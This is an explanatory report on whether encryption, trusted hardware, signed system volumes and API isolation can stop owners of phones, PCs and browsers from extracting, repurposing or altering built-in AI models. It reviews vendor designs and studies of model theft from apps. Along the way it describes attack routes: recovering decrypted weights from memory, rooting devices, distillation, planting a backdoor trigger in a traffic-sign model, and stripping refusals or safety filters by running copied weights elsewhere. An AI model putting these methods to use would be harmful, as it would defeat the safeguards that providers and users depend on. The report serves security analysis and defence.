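# Whether technical barriers can restrict access to AI models on consumer devices

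## What does it mean to restrict access to a model on someone else's device?

Access restrictions on AI models are technical measures that companies use to try to control who can run, copy or change the models they offer to the public through phones, computers, browsers or cars. Some of these models are stored on the device, while others stay in a data centre and answer requests over the internet. The measures descend from software copy protection and from the locks on games consoles, films and music. They share a problem with those earlier protections, which is that the person the company wants to stop usually owns the device the lock is on.

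### Weights, inference and where the model runs

An AI model of the current kind is mostly a very long list of numbers. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron combines the outputs of neurons in the layer before it. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, an early proposal for running secret models on phones, give the arithmetic for one neuron:

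w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the incoming outputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, another learned number. Connecting every neuron in a layer of 1,000 to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000 takes a million weights. The language models that now run on phones have billions. Training, which is slow and expensive, finds good values for the weights. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's structure can do inference without the training data or the computers used for training.

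A model file usually includes the structure too. A typical file contains the weights, the order of the computations, the expected form of inputs and outputs, and extras such as the vocabulary, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A thief who gets the whole file has nearly everything needed to run the model elsewhere.

An on-device model's weights are stored and run on the user's device. In cloud-only inference, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the device only gathers the input, sends a request and displays the answer. Companies accept the risks of shipping a model because local inference keeps the user's data on the device, reduces waiting time and works without a connection.

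A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published its weights for download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open-weight" describes who may have the weights rather than where the model runs. An open-weight model can run on a laptop or on a rented server, and its developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and data anyone may take. The main case here is awkward because the company regards the model as closed but has copied it onto millions of devices.

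### Four things to prevent, and four kinds of people

"Protecting the model" can mean any of four aims, and a barrier may serve one of them while doing nothing for the rest.

The most familiar goal of restricting access is to stop extraction, which means obtaining a usable copy of a model's weights and structure from a device or app without permission. A company may have spent heavily on private training data or an unusual design, and a competitor with a copy benefits from that spending.

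A provider may also want to stop people from running the model outside its intended app. People can do this without reading the model's weights. For example, if a phone has a capable language model built in, the developer of an unrelated app might find a way to send it requests and avoid paying for a server.

A company may also withhold features from certain devices or places. It can do this with an eligibility check, which uses the device's model number, region, account or hardware to decide whether it may use a feature. Someone trying to bypass the check may have no interest in the model's weights and only want the feature switched on. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) classes bypassing licence checks as software tampering, and bypassing an eligibility check is often much the same. The attacker changes the program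 around the model, not the model itself.

Finally, a provider may want to stop people from altering the model itself. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts the model from an app that recognises traffic signs, plants a hidden trigger in it, puts it back and then places a matching mark on a real sign. The victim in this case is another user. The attacker can also be somebody in the supply chain. The threat model in *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking which language model a device is running, centres on parties such as resellers, who might use the hardware to run a model that the device maker never approved. A device's owner might also alter a model to remove its refusals.

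These aims differ in difficulty. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, argued that tying a program to one machine is easier than protecting a song or film, because it requires only resistance to tampering, while protecting a song or film also requires keeping a secret hidden. By that reasoning, an eligibility check should be easier to defend than the secrecy of the weights. But the paper also said that every software copy-protection system deployed up to then had been broken.

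How strong a barrier must be depends on who is trying to get past it, and a weak one is enough to stop ordinary users. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson (2020) recalls working in 1981 for a firm whose stock-control software displayed a fault message every few months, with instructions to ring for help. When customers rang, the firm checked their licence and gave them a password. A customer who understood the trick could have defeated it easily, but it worked because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who rang the number.

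Hobbyists are another matter, since many of them enjoy the work. Rival firms have more money and more to lose: Anderson notes that dodging licence controls became unattractive to large companies once a few of them had been sued. States have the most resources and need not fear a lawsuit. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use a scale that puts rough figures on such differences:

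| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| Professional, opportunistic | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or industrial espionage | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

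Most hobbyists belong in the first two rows and a determined rival firm in the third. Ordinary users fall below the first row. But RAND's scale describes attacks on an AI company's own systems, where an outsider in the lower attacker classes starts with no access to the target. Someone attacking a phone they bought already has that access, so the same budget should achieve more.

### Why the owner has the advantage

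Restricting access to a model on someone else's device means protecting it from the person who receives it. Specialists in software protection call this adversary a "man at the end", someone who fully controls the machine running the protected software and can pause the program, inspect its memory or replace the operating system. Ordinary encryption, by contrast, protects a message between two parties who trust each other from an eavesdropper.

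A model file may be encrypted in storage, where a copy of it is useless without the key. But to answer a question, the device has to decrypt the weights, load them into memory and multiply them by the input. The attacker's own machine then holds the weights in usable form, and it must have access to the key as well. VanNostrand and colleagues assume that the user will succeed in leaking the model if its data is ever unencrypted in memory or storage that the ordinary operating system can read. Huang and colleagues similarly require any defence to cover every form the model takes on the device, not just the file that shipped.

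Recent work assumes an attacker at least as powerful. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the device owner lets the protected model run as designed, records everything that becomes visible, and compares the recordings with the public model the protected one was made from.

Cryptographers have techniques with strong guarantees against this kind of adversary, but Basile and colleagues (2023) judged that they slow software by orders of magnitude and are rarely practical. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 571 papers in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* and concluded that current practical methods cannot completely prevent attacks, and that an attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed.

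An attacker who reaches a model's file still has to reconstruct a complete, working model from it. Huang and colleagues are not optimistic about defences, but they describe stealing models from phones as far from trivial, because developers use their own encryption and unusual software formats.

Providers have four families of barrier to choose from.

Device checks test the device or account before a feature will run. They may look for a jailbroken or rooted device, whose owner has gained system privileges that the maker withholds. Stronger checks require attestation, in which the device sends cryptographic proof of what hardware and software it is running.

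Encryption makes the stored model unreadable without a key. Obfuscation rewrites a model or program so that it still works but is hard to read or reuse.

Protected hardware, usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of the processor isolated so that the main operating system cannot read what runs in it. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for phones, does not claim that this isolation protects against physical attacks on memory or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

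If a model stays on a server, its weights never reach the user. The user can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation.

The first three families are attempts to manage the owner's advantage, and only the server removes it. Anderson similarly concluded that the lasting way to protect software in general from people with debuggers was to keep some critical code where they could not copy it.

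### When a barrier counts as effective

If a barrier cannot completely prevent access, "effective" has to mean something measurable. Useful measures are how much a bypass costs, how long the barrier lasts, what share of users get past it, and whether everyone can use a bypass once one person finds it.

Specialists prefer to judge a protection by the resources an attacker needs to defeat it. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) takes up a 2009 proposal to define a protection's strength as the extra resources that an attacker's analysis needs because of it. De Sutter and colleagues express the goal in commercial terms, as making the attacker's return on investment negative. A firm that could license a comparable model for $100,000 has no reason to spend $1 million extracting one. This reasoning is sound for firms but much weaker for hobbyists,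 who, as Anderson recounts, removed copy protection for sport and raced each other to put the results online. A protection that deters a well-funded company may therefore fail to deter a student with enough free time.

How long a barrier lasts also matters, and the natural comparison is with the AI model's useful life. Biddle and colleagues estimated that the copy-protection systems of their day lasted "months to years", though they conceded that most of what those systems protected was of little interest and was available unprotected anyway. If a company replaces the AI model on its phones every year, a barrier that holds for eighteen months serves its commercial purpose. If the worry is that the model can help somebody do harm, the same barrier only delays misuse, because the old model will be just as capable once the barrier fails.

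The share of users who get around a restriction matters most for eligibility checks. A company that withholds a feature in one region may barely notice if one device owner in a thousand there gets it working, but it will notice if a third of them do.

The strength of a barrier is hard to measure in advance. De Sutter and colleagues found no generally accepted method for evaluating the strength of a software protection, and only 7 of the 571 papers they reviewed both introduced a new technique and tested how adversaries might respond to it. Basile and colleagues add that no metric of effectiveness has been validated empirically, and that vendors' contracts often forbid customers to analyse the protected code. The seller's word and the designer's own tests therefore deserve less trust than a record of what happened once the public had the product.

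The fourth measure can outweigh the other three. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak in the "break once, break everywhere" sense if what somebody learns by breaking one copy lets all the other users break theirs. A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose that 5,000 people attack a barrier, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that a given attacker fails is 0.999. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

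1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

If that person can publish the result, the barrier has almost certainly failed for everybody. If each device has to be broken into separately, the same odds let through about five of the 5,000, or 0.1%, which most companies would consider a great success.

Even if a stronger barrier cut each attacker's chance of success tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 39%. To bring that below 5%, each attacker's chance would have to fall to roughly 0.001%.

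The attackers' chances of success are probably not independent, because attackers often try the same methods on the same software. In the extreme case, if all 5,000 use a single method that works for all of them or for none, the chance of any success falls back to 0.1%. Attackers also share notes, which raises the chance of success because each published failure narrows the search for the next person. The 0.1% figure is also invented. The example therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that a barrier nearly everyone fails to break can still be worthless if a success can be copied.

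Whether a successful attack can be copied depends on which of the four aims it defeats. Weights are the worst case. When every device carries the same model, giving each device its own encryption key helps little, because every key unlocks the same weights and a single decrypted copy runs anywhere. De Sutter and colleagues recommend varying the protection from device to device to stop an attack from spreading. This limits the reuse of an attack method, but it doesn't stop people from sharing a copy that has already been decrypted.

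Eligibility checks can be more effective. If a server ties a feature to a particular account, or to a secret inside a particular chip, bypassing the check on one phone doesn't help the owner of another. A check that exists only in the device's software is more vulnerable, because one person can work out how to modify the software and share the modification.

Many bypasses fall between these extremes. Once a method is public, other owners can use it, but each has to apply it to their own device and may void the warranty or break the phone by doing so. The share of users who get past the restriction depends on how much effort and risk that involves.

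## How are built-in models stored and guarded on phones, computers and browsers?

Apple, Google and Microsoft all put language models on their customers' devices, and each has published a fair amount about the security around them. Most of that security stops malicious software from altering the operating system or keeps users' text private, rather than keeping the models' weights secret. In browsers, much of it manages a very large download. The clearest exception is an encryption option that Apple offers other companies for the models inside their apps, which protects a model only if its developer switches it on.

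### Use without the weights

An app normally uses a built-in model through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can send to another. The app sends text, the operating system or browser runs the model and returns the answer, and the app never receives the weights. Cloud-only inference works the same way, except that the model runs on a remote server instead of on the same device as the app.

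Apple opens its language model to outside developers in this way, through an interface called the Foundation Models framework. Google's Android developer guide *Gemini Nano* describes a similar arrangement for the model of the same name, and Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* describes one for the language model in Windows.

Saving storage is a large part of the reason for having apps share one built-in model. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 4 GB if each weight occupies one byte, so ten apps, each with its own copy, would fill about 40 GB of a phone. Google recommends the shared model to developers partly because they don't have to distribute, update or find room for it.

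The API also prevents app developers from getting the weights. Even a company whose app is on a million phones gets no more of the model than the API returns. But the API doesn't protect the weights from the phone's owner, whose access depends on how the device stores them.

Providers also attach their safety filters at the API. Google checks both requests and answers inside AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano. Microsoft's filter screens for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. App developers can loosen or tighten it, but Microsoft says the worst material stays blocked at every setting. These filters are separate from the weights, so a person who copied the weights could run them in other software without the filters. The copy would still have any caution the model learned in training, because that is stored in the weights.

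A local API does not prevent distillation, and the provider is less likely to notice it when inference runs locally. Google says AICore keeps no record of requests or answers after processing them. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*, prompts and outputs do not go to Microsoft or anyone else during inference. These commitments protect users, but they also mean that neither company has logs it could check for someone collecting answers in bulk.

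### Apple's seal on the operating system

On an iPhone or iPad, the protection begins when the device starts. The Boot ROM, a small program fixed in the chip, contains Apple's public key. According to Apple, it uses this key to check Apple's signature on the next program, the bootloader, before letting it run. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the device will not start normally, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

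This sequence establishes that the right kernel is running. A mechanism called the signed system volume extends the checking to the operating system's files. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains it as a tree of hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in this case, and even a slight change in the data gives a different fingerprint. Suppose that the volume held only two files, A and B. With H standing for the hash function, the top of the tree would be

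seal = H( H(A), H(B) )

Changing a single weight of a model stored in file A would change H(A), and therefore the seal. The real volume has many more files and layers, but the seal is still the top hash and depends on every byte. Apple signs it. An owner who altered the model could recompute the whole tree, but could not produce Apple's signature for the new seal without Apple's private key.

When the device installs an update, it recomputes the seal from the files and compares the result with the value Apple signed. It checks the seal again each time it starts up. Whenever a program reads data from the volume, the system hashes the data and withholds it if the hash is wrong, so the program would never receive a tampered file.

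Apple introduced the signed volume in macOS 11 and extended it to iPhones and iPads with iOS 15 and iPadOS 15. Mac owners can turn it off only if FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption, is also off. iPhone and iPad owners can't turn it off.

None of these measures hides the files. Apple says that the Mac's system volume no longer needs encryption because the seal gives system files equivalent protection in storage. The seal makes any change to the files detectable, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading them. In older versions of macOS, FileVault did encrypt the system files, but the key depended on the user's password, so the encryption could protect the files from a thief but not from the owner.

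Apple's account covers operating-system content in general and does not mention AI models, but it implies that a model shipped on the system volume gets the same protection as everything else there. A model downloaded between system updates cannot be added to the volume without breaking the seal, so the device has to store it elsewhere and verify it another way.

Of the four aims, the seal serves only one, preventing alteration, and only on the device itself. Someone with a copy of the model on another computer can change it freely, but the seal stops them from putting the changed version back on the device. The seal also depends on an uncompromised kernel, because the kernel does the checking each time software reads a file. An owner who jailbreaks a phone and gains control of the kernel may be able to get around the check.

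### Core ML encryption

Many apps include their own models, such as one that recognises flowers in photographs. Core ML is Apple's software for running them. *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (Katti and Durant, 2020), presented at Apple's developer conference, describes a way for developers to encrypt these models.

To encrypt a model, the developer requests a key from Apple's server, which generates one, keeps it and sends back a copy. When the developer builds the app, Apple's tools on the developer's computer compile the model into the form that devices run and encrypt the result. The cipher is AES-128, according to a security consultant's analysis, *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026). AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for an attacker to find the right one by guessing. An attacker would instead look for a place where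 the key or the decrypted model already exists.

The encrypted model reaches the user's device either with the app or in a separate download from Apple's servers, and it stays encrypted in transit and in storage. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely on the device. Pastuszak reports that FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key and the decryption, and that Apple has heavily obfuscated it. Core ML then decrypts the model into memory, and Katti and Durant say the decrypted version exists only there.

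| Stage | With encryption on | With encryption off |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Encrypted model | Readable model |
| Storage on the device | Encrypted model | Readable model |
| Memory, while the app uses the model | Readable model | Readable model |

Encryption therefore stops someone who unpacks the app or copies its files from reading the model, but it no longer protects the model once it is decrypted in memory to run. On an iPhone, that decrypted copy is still hard to reach because the owner cannot normally read another program's memory. Much of the strength of Core ML encryption thus depends on the phone's other protections, some of which jailbreaking removes.

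Apple's design also favours convenience. The app needs to contact Apple for the key only the first time it loads the model. It can then run offline, but Apple cannot use the key server to keep checking who is running the model. Requiring a new key every week would let a developer cut off a compromised device, but the app would also stop working for anyone who had been offline too long.

Apple's encryption option is mainly meant to prevent model extraction. It should also help confine a model to its intended app, since Apple ties each key to the developer account that built the app, so a rival's app could not simply load a copied file.

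Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* says that each model is encrypted only if the developer requests it when building the app. Pastuszak thinks that without encryption, other people can extract the model and, with some work, run it in another app. The compiled format will not run on Android or Windows, which inconveniences someone trying to steal the model but hardly prevents it.

Compatibility problems may discourage some developers from encrypting their models. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, one developer reported that an encrypted model loaded on two recent MacBook Airs with Apple's own chips but not on a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel chip. The same model loaded on the Intel machine when it was not encrypted. This is a single report, but if the problem is general, a company that wants to support both kinds of Mac has to send Intel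 users an unencrypted copy, which exposes the weights it encrypted for everyone else.

### AICore on Android

Gemini Nano belongs to Google, not to app developers, and Android treats it as part of the system. Android's AICore service downloads the model, keeps it up to date and runs it on the phone's AI hardware. Apps send AICore requests to summarise, proofread or rewrite text, describe an image, recognise speech, or respond to the developer's own prompt.

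Google describes two restrictions on AICore. First, it is isolated from most other software packages on the phone. The exceptions are certain system packages, and Google can change that list only through a full Android update, so a newly installed app cannot add itself. Second, AICore has no direct internet access. It requests model downloads through a separate component whose source code is public, so that outsiders can inspect what passes between the phone and the network.

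Google presents both measures as privacy protections, and that is the most plausible explanation for them. AICore handles whatever people type into their messages and notes. If an attacker used a flaw to take control of it, the lack of a direct internet connection would make it harder to send that text anywhere. The weights don't need this protection because they came from Google's servers and are not personal to the user.

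A useful side effect of the isolation for Google is that other apps cannot read the model. The owner of an ordinary phone can't easily read it either, because Android blocks access to system services' private files, but rooting the phone removes that obstacle. Google does not claim in its guide to have encrypted the weights or hidden them from an owner with full privileges, so AICore is best understood as a barrier to extraction by other apps. It also makes alteration harder, because ordinary apps cannot replace the model that the service runs.

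Google recommends stronger measures against misuse only for the cloud. When a phone cannot handle a request, an app can fall back on a larger Gemini model on Google's servers. Google advises developers who use this option to protect the service with attestation and to keep sensitive system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model, on the server. This advice suggests that Google does not consider the phone a good place to keep a developer's secrets.

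### Models in Chrome and Edge

Google also supplies Gemini Nano with Chrome on desktop computers, but it has much less control over those machines. Chrome usually runs on another company's operating system, and the computer's owner can normally install any software and read any file.

Chrome downloads its built-in model only when a website or one of the browser's own features needs it, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). It then runs a short test of the graphics processor to choose a version. Fast computers get one with about 4 billion weights, and slower ones get one with about 2 billion. At one byte per weight, the larger version would take up about 4 GB. Some computers can run the model on their main processor instead of the graphics processor, and those that don't meet the requirements get no model.

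Chrome checks for a new version of its built-in model each time it starts. Updates replace the whole model because the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying only the changes would be slow. Chrome deletes the model if the disk is running out of space, if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the computer has not met other conditions for 30 days. It may delete the model while a website is using it, and it does not download the model again until a website or extension asks for it.

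These rules are about speed and disk space. Google does not mention encrypting the stored model, and encryption would protect the model less in Chrome than on an iPhone, because Chrome would have to keep the key on a computer that the user controls. Chrome can remove or replace only its own copy of the model, so a copy that the user has saved elsewhere still works.

Microsoft's Edge browser follows the same pattern. Microsoft's *Prompt API* describes an early version in which Edge downloaded the Phi-4-mini model the first time a website requested it and shared it among all websites. The computer needed at least 20 GB of free storage, and Edge deleted the model if free space fell below 10 GB.

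Google and Microsoft built their browser APIs so that unrelated developers could use the models, not to confine each model to one app. Both browsers do withhold the model from certain devices, and the stated reason is that a weak computer would run it badly. Edge's model, Phi-4-mini, was not secret either, because Microsoft had already published its weights.

### Windows and the move to public weights

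The language model in Windows has been Phi Silica, which has 3.8 billion weights. Microsoft designed it for Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI processor, and installs and updates it on them automatically through Windows Update. Microsoft later extended Phi Silica to other PCs with suitable graphics processors. Those PCs download the same weights on demand, and their users can remove them. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* welcomed the control this gave users over models that Windows had previously stored without their permission.

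Apps use Phi Silica through Windows APIs, and developers need Microsoft's authorisation to use some of these APIs. This helps control which software runs the model. Microsoft also lets developers adjust the model's behaviour in a limited way by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they load alongside the original model without changing it.

Microsoft says that Phi Silica runs inside "the trusted environment of the operating system", by which it means that the model is not exposed to requests from the network and that the user's text stays on the PC. The phrase does not refer to a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the operating system. Microsoft does not promise to prevent a PC's owner from reading the weights.

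How built-in models are stored and guarded is about to matter much less. On 19 November 2026, Microsoft released the weights of Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion weights, and made it Edge's built-in model in place of Phi-4-mini. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that the model's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Microsoft (2026) had announced the plan in June, with July as the target. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese guide to models that people can run at home, says the model needs at least 8 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs have.

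Aion Instruct will also replace Phi Silica in Windows. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) reports that Microsoft aims to bring it to ordinary users in late January 2027. Faisal reports that Microsoft plans to optimise the model further for Windows and pair it with a content-moderation model, so the Windows copy may not match the published file exactly. But a hobbyist or rival firm would gain little by extracting a tuned copy of a model they can download legally.

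Microsoft evidently doesn't think a model of this size is worth keeping secret, but it still controls the copy that Windows manages. Al-Joundi says that Aion Instruct will put an invisible watermark in its text, to meet rules in some regions about identifying AI output. Microsoft can apply the watermark and its content filter to every app that uses the Windows APIs, but it cannot impose them on someone who changes the published weights and runs them with other software.

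The designs differ a good deal in whom they keep out:

| Design | Main purpose | Which of the four aims it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's signed system volume | Integrity of the operating system | Preventing alteration on the device | Reading and copying files |
| Core ML encryption | Secrecy of app developers' models | Preventing extraction; to some extent, confining a model to its app | The readable copy in memory; models whose developers leave encryption off |
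| AICore on Android | Users' privacy and a shared model | Preventing extraction and alteration by other apps | An owner who roots the phone |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Managing a large download | Withholding the model from unsuitable computers | Copying by the computer's owner |
| Phi Silica in Windows | Local processing and a shared model | Controlling which apps use the model | Microsoft promises no secrecy from the PC's owner |
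| Aion Instruct in Edge, and soon Windows | Local processing and a shared model | Withholding the built-in copy from unsuitable computers | Everything else, since the weights are public |

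## How often have models been copied off the devices they ship on?

Researchers have mostly measured how many models they could copy, not how many models other people have stolen. They found that a large share of the models in phone apps had no protection, and they could often get past encryption once they had the app running. But the copied files do not always contain a working model, and some of the more sophisticated attacks have worked poorly outside the laboratory.

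### Models that anyone could read

The large surveys begin in 2018, when running AI on phones was new. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined the 500 most-downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all, and found that 211 used deep learning, most often to improve how people looked in photos. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, so at least 41.6% had neither protection. Xu and colleagues called the unprotected models trivial to extract.

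Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They found models in 1,468 of them, and 602 of those apps (41%) left their models in readable form. Anyone could copy a model from one of these 602 by downloading and unpacking the app.

The 41% is close to the 41.6% from 2018 only by coincidence, because Xu and colleagues counted models, while Sun and colleagues counted apps. Sun and colleagues also ignored obfuscation, reasoning that a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it. They treated a model as protected only if its contents looked as random as encrypted data. By that test, 4,254 of the 6,522 individual models, or about 65%, had no protection.

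A fairer comparison covers only Google Play and counts only encryption. Xu and colleagues found that 19.2% of models there were encrypted, and Sun and colleagues found that 23% of distinct models were.

Model protection was much more common among companies that sell models. SenseTime, a Chinese firm, licenses face-recognition software to other companies' apps. More than 79% of the apps using its software had protected models, compared with around 20% of apps using TensorFlow, Google's free AI software. SenseTime has more to lose from a leak than a developer adding a camera filter to an app, and its customers also had encryption software ready to use.

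The largest survey is *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), by Nayan, Guo and colleagues. They gathered about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 model files, many of them duplicates. Of all the files, 48.81% were readable, as were 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models. The readable share rose between 2020 and 2023, even though developers had more warnings and defences available by then.

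The gap between 48.81% and 33.83% means that unprotected models were shared more widely than protected ones. By a rough calculation from the rounded totals, each distinct unprotected model appeared about eight times in the collection on average, and each protected one about four times. Some of the widely shared files are probably public models. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers sometimes put an existing pre-trained model directly into an app. Every survey of this kind therefore overstates the problem to some extent, because it counts freely available models, which need no protection, as unprotected.

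*THEMIS* is about watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. To test their method, the researchers searched Google Play for apps with models in one popular Google format. They found 403 such apps, containing 1,345 readable models (98%) and 21 encrypted ones. The search may have missed some encrypted models, because it looked for files with recognisable names, and a developer who encrypts a model may well disguise its name too. The high share of readable models is therefore not good evidence that protection had become much rarer since 2020.

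Nayan and colleagues suspect that so many developers leave encryption off because most of the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one kind of AI software. Speed does not explain it, since decrypting a 1 MB file took 0.02 seconds when they timed it on a Pixel 6, a 2021 Google phone. Sun and colleagues wrote to 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not realised that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two more said they had no practical way to prevent leaks, and one of those was waiting for better hardware.

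### How well encryption held

A device has to decrypt a model to run it, so Sun and colleagues also tried to recover models from the apps that did encrypt them. They deliberately kept the attack simple, to represent a knowledgeable person without exceptional skill. Several different success rates can be drawn from their results, depending on where one starts counting:

| Stage | Number of apps |
|---|---|
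| Contained models | 1,468 |
| Left the models readable | 602 |
| Appeared to encrypt the models | 866 |
| Picked for an attempt at recovery | 82 |
| AI feature ran during the attempt | 29 |
| Model recovered | 18 |
| Contained the same protected models as those 18 | 347 |

The paper's headline figure is that 66% of protected apps leaked their models. This is based on successful copying from 18 of the 29 apps whose AI features ran, which is actually 62%. The success rate across all 82 apps was 22%.

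The other 53 apps mostly failed for reasons unrelated to encryption. Many of the Chinese ones were banking or lending apps that required a local bank account or phone number before they could be used. A thief who wanted one particular model would presumably find a way to open an account. A few of the 82 turned out not to use encryption, or not to use AI. The 62% is therefore a better measure of how well encryption held when tested, and the 22% is a better guide to how far a small team gets when it works through a list of apps.

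The researchers did not attack the 347 apps individually. Those apps contained the same models, protected in the same way, as the 18 that had leaked. They make up about 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models. The number is high because many apps license their models from the same few suppliers, so a model can leak through one app even if another app maker protects its own copy perfectly. One model appeared in 81 apps. It checked that a live person, not a photograph, was in front of the camera, which is a common step in proving one's identity to a bank.

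Extra layers of encryption did not protect the models that had them. One online lender had encrypted each of its models and then the bundle containing them, but the researchers still recovered the models. The maker of a malware detector had left its model readable but encrypted the description of the inputs it expected, hoping the model would be useless without it, and the researchers recovered that description too.

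Four years later, Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on newer apps. Only 27 of their distinct models were both encrypted and in a format the tool could handle. They tried ten of these, picked at random, and recovered no complete, usable models. They ran into familiar obstacles: apps that required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts, and apps that would not run under observation. If each attempt had the 22% chance of success from the earlier study, all ten would fail about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08), so the result is weak evidence that encryption had improved.

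*THEMIS* gives some reason to think that the protection of models had not improved much. In a small pilot, the older approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, because some of the recovered files lacked the notes that describe a model's inputs and outputs, and other apps used custom decryption routines that the tool did not recognise. The researchers then built a better tool and compared the two on the 21 encrypted models in their main sample. The old approach recovered 7 (33.33%) and the new one recovered 19 (90.48%).

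Twenty-one models is a small sample, and the new tool's designers ran the comparison themselves. Still, the jump from 7 to 19 is too large to be explained by one or two lucky cases. It also shows that this sort of protection weakens over time, because attackers can use current tools against encryption that hasn't changed since the developer last updated it.

Other extraction methods have been less successful. Some researchers try to work out a model from side effects of running it, such as timing or memory traffic, without seeing the decrypted file. Nayan and colleagues repeated one such attack and reproduced the published results on the original test models, but the attack failed on models from real apps. They could not run another because it supported only outdated hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 papers on attacks and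 defences, concludes from this work that the advanced methods often succeed in laboratory tests but frequently fail on real applications. A 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues similarly found that many attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about the target.

These failures are less reassuring than they seem, because a thief has no reason to measure a chip's timing if the app stores the model unencrypted.

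### From a copied file to a working model

Nayan and colleagues' collection contained 16,500 model files, but slightly more than half were not readable. Tsiatsikas and colleagues confuse finding these files with recovering the models when they write that Nayan and colleagues "successfully extracted 16,500 ML models".

Even a readable model file can be unusable. A model that identifies birds, for example, takes in a grid of numbers and outputs another set of numbers. To use it, somebody has to know how to turn a photograph into the right grid and which output stands for which bird. That information may be in the app's code instead of the model file. Nayan and colleagues think a thief has the best chance with a common type of model that does a common job, such as reading bank cards, because its inputs and outputs are easy to guess.

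Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models that a thief could use directly, because the models took ordinary images or video as input and ran on widely available software.

By contrast, researchers have recovered only part of Apple's filter for unwanted text messages. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the small models inside Apple's operating systems, recovered every weight in the neural network for the American English version. The network's input is a set of numbers that another component produces from the text, and the researchers could not find that component in any of the files they collected. They made a substitute, and they warn that their results for this filter describe the network with the substitute attached, not the product that Apple ships.

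A model's compressed form is a much smaller obstacle. Developers often shrink models for phones through quantisation, which saves space and battery by storing each weight less precisely. For example, a weight of 0.3712 might be stored as the whole number 37, along with a scale of 0.01. Anyone with the file can multiply the two to get 0.37, which is usually close enough.

Someone can also use a model without solving any of these problems, by making the app run it. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, built an automated tool that makes an app run its own model on inputs the researchers supply. They tried it on 1,511 popular Google Play apps, chosen in September 2021, and got meaningful results from 1,250 (82.73%).

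This is the highest success rate in any of the large app studies, but it measures something different because Ren and colleagues did not need to read the weights. Custom file formats therefore gave little protection, and the tool worked on 88.43% of the 821 apps that used one. Encryption doesn't help much either, because the app decrypts the model as it normally would. The tool also got past licence checks, which are part of the app's normal start-up.

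*DeMistify* defeats the second of the four aims from the first section, confining a model to its intended app, but it does not extract the model. Its user still depends on the original app and cannot retrain the model or build it into a different product. But Ren and colleagues point out that an attacker could run the app on a rented server and offer its AI feature to the public as a free service, which would hurt the owner nearly as much as a leak. The attacker could also send the model unlimited queries, as someone trying to fool or imitate it would need to do.

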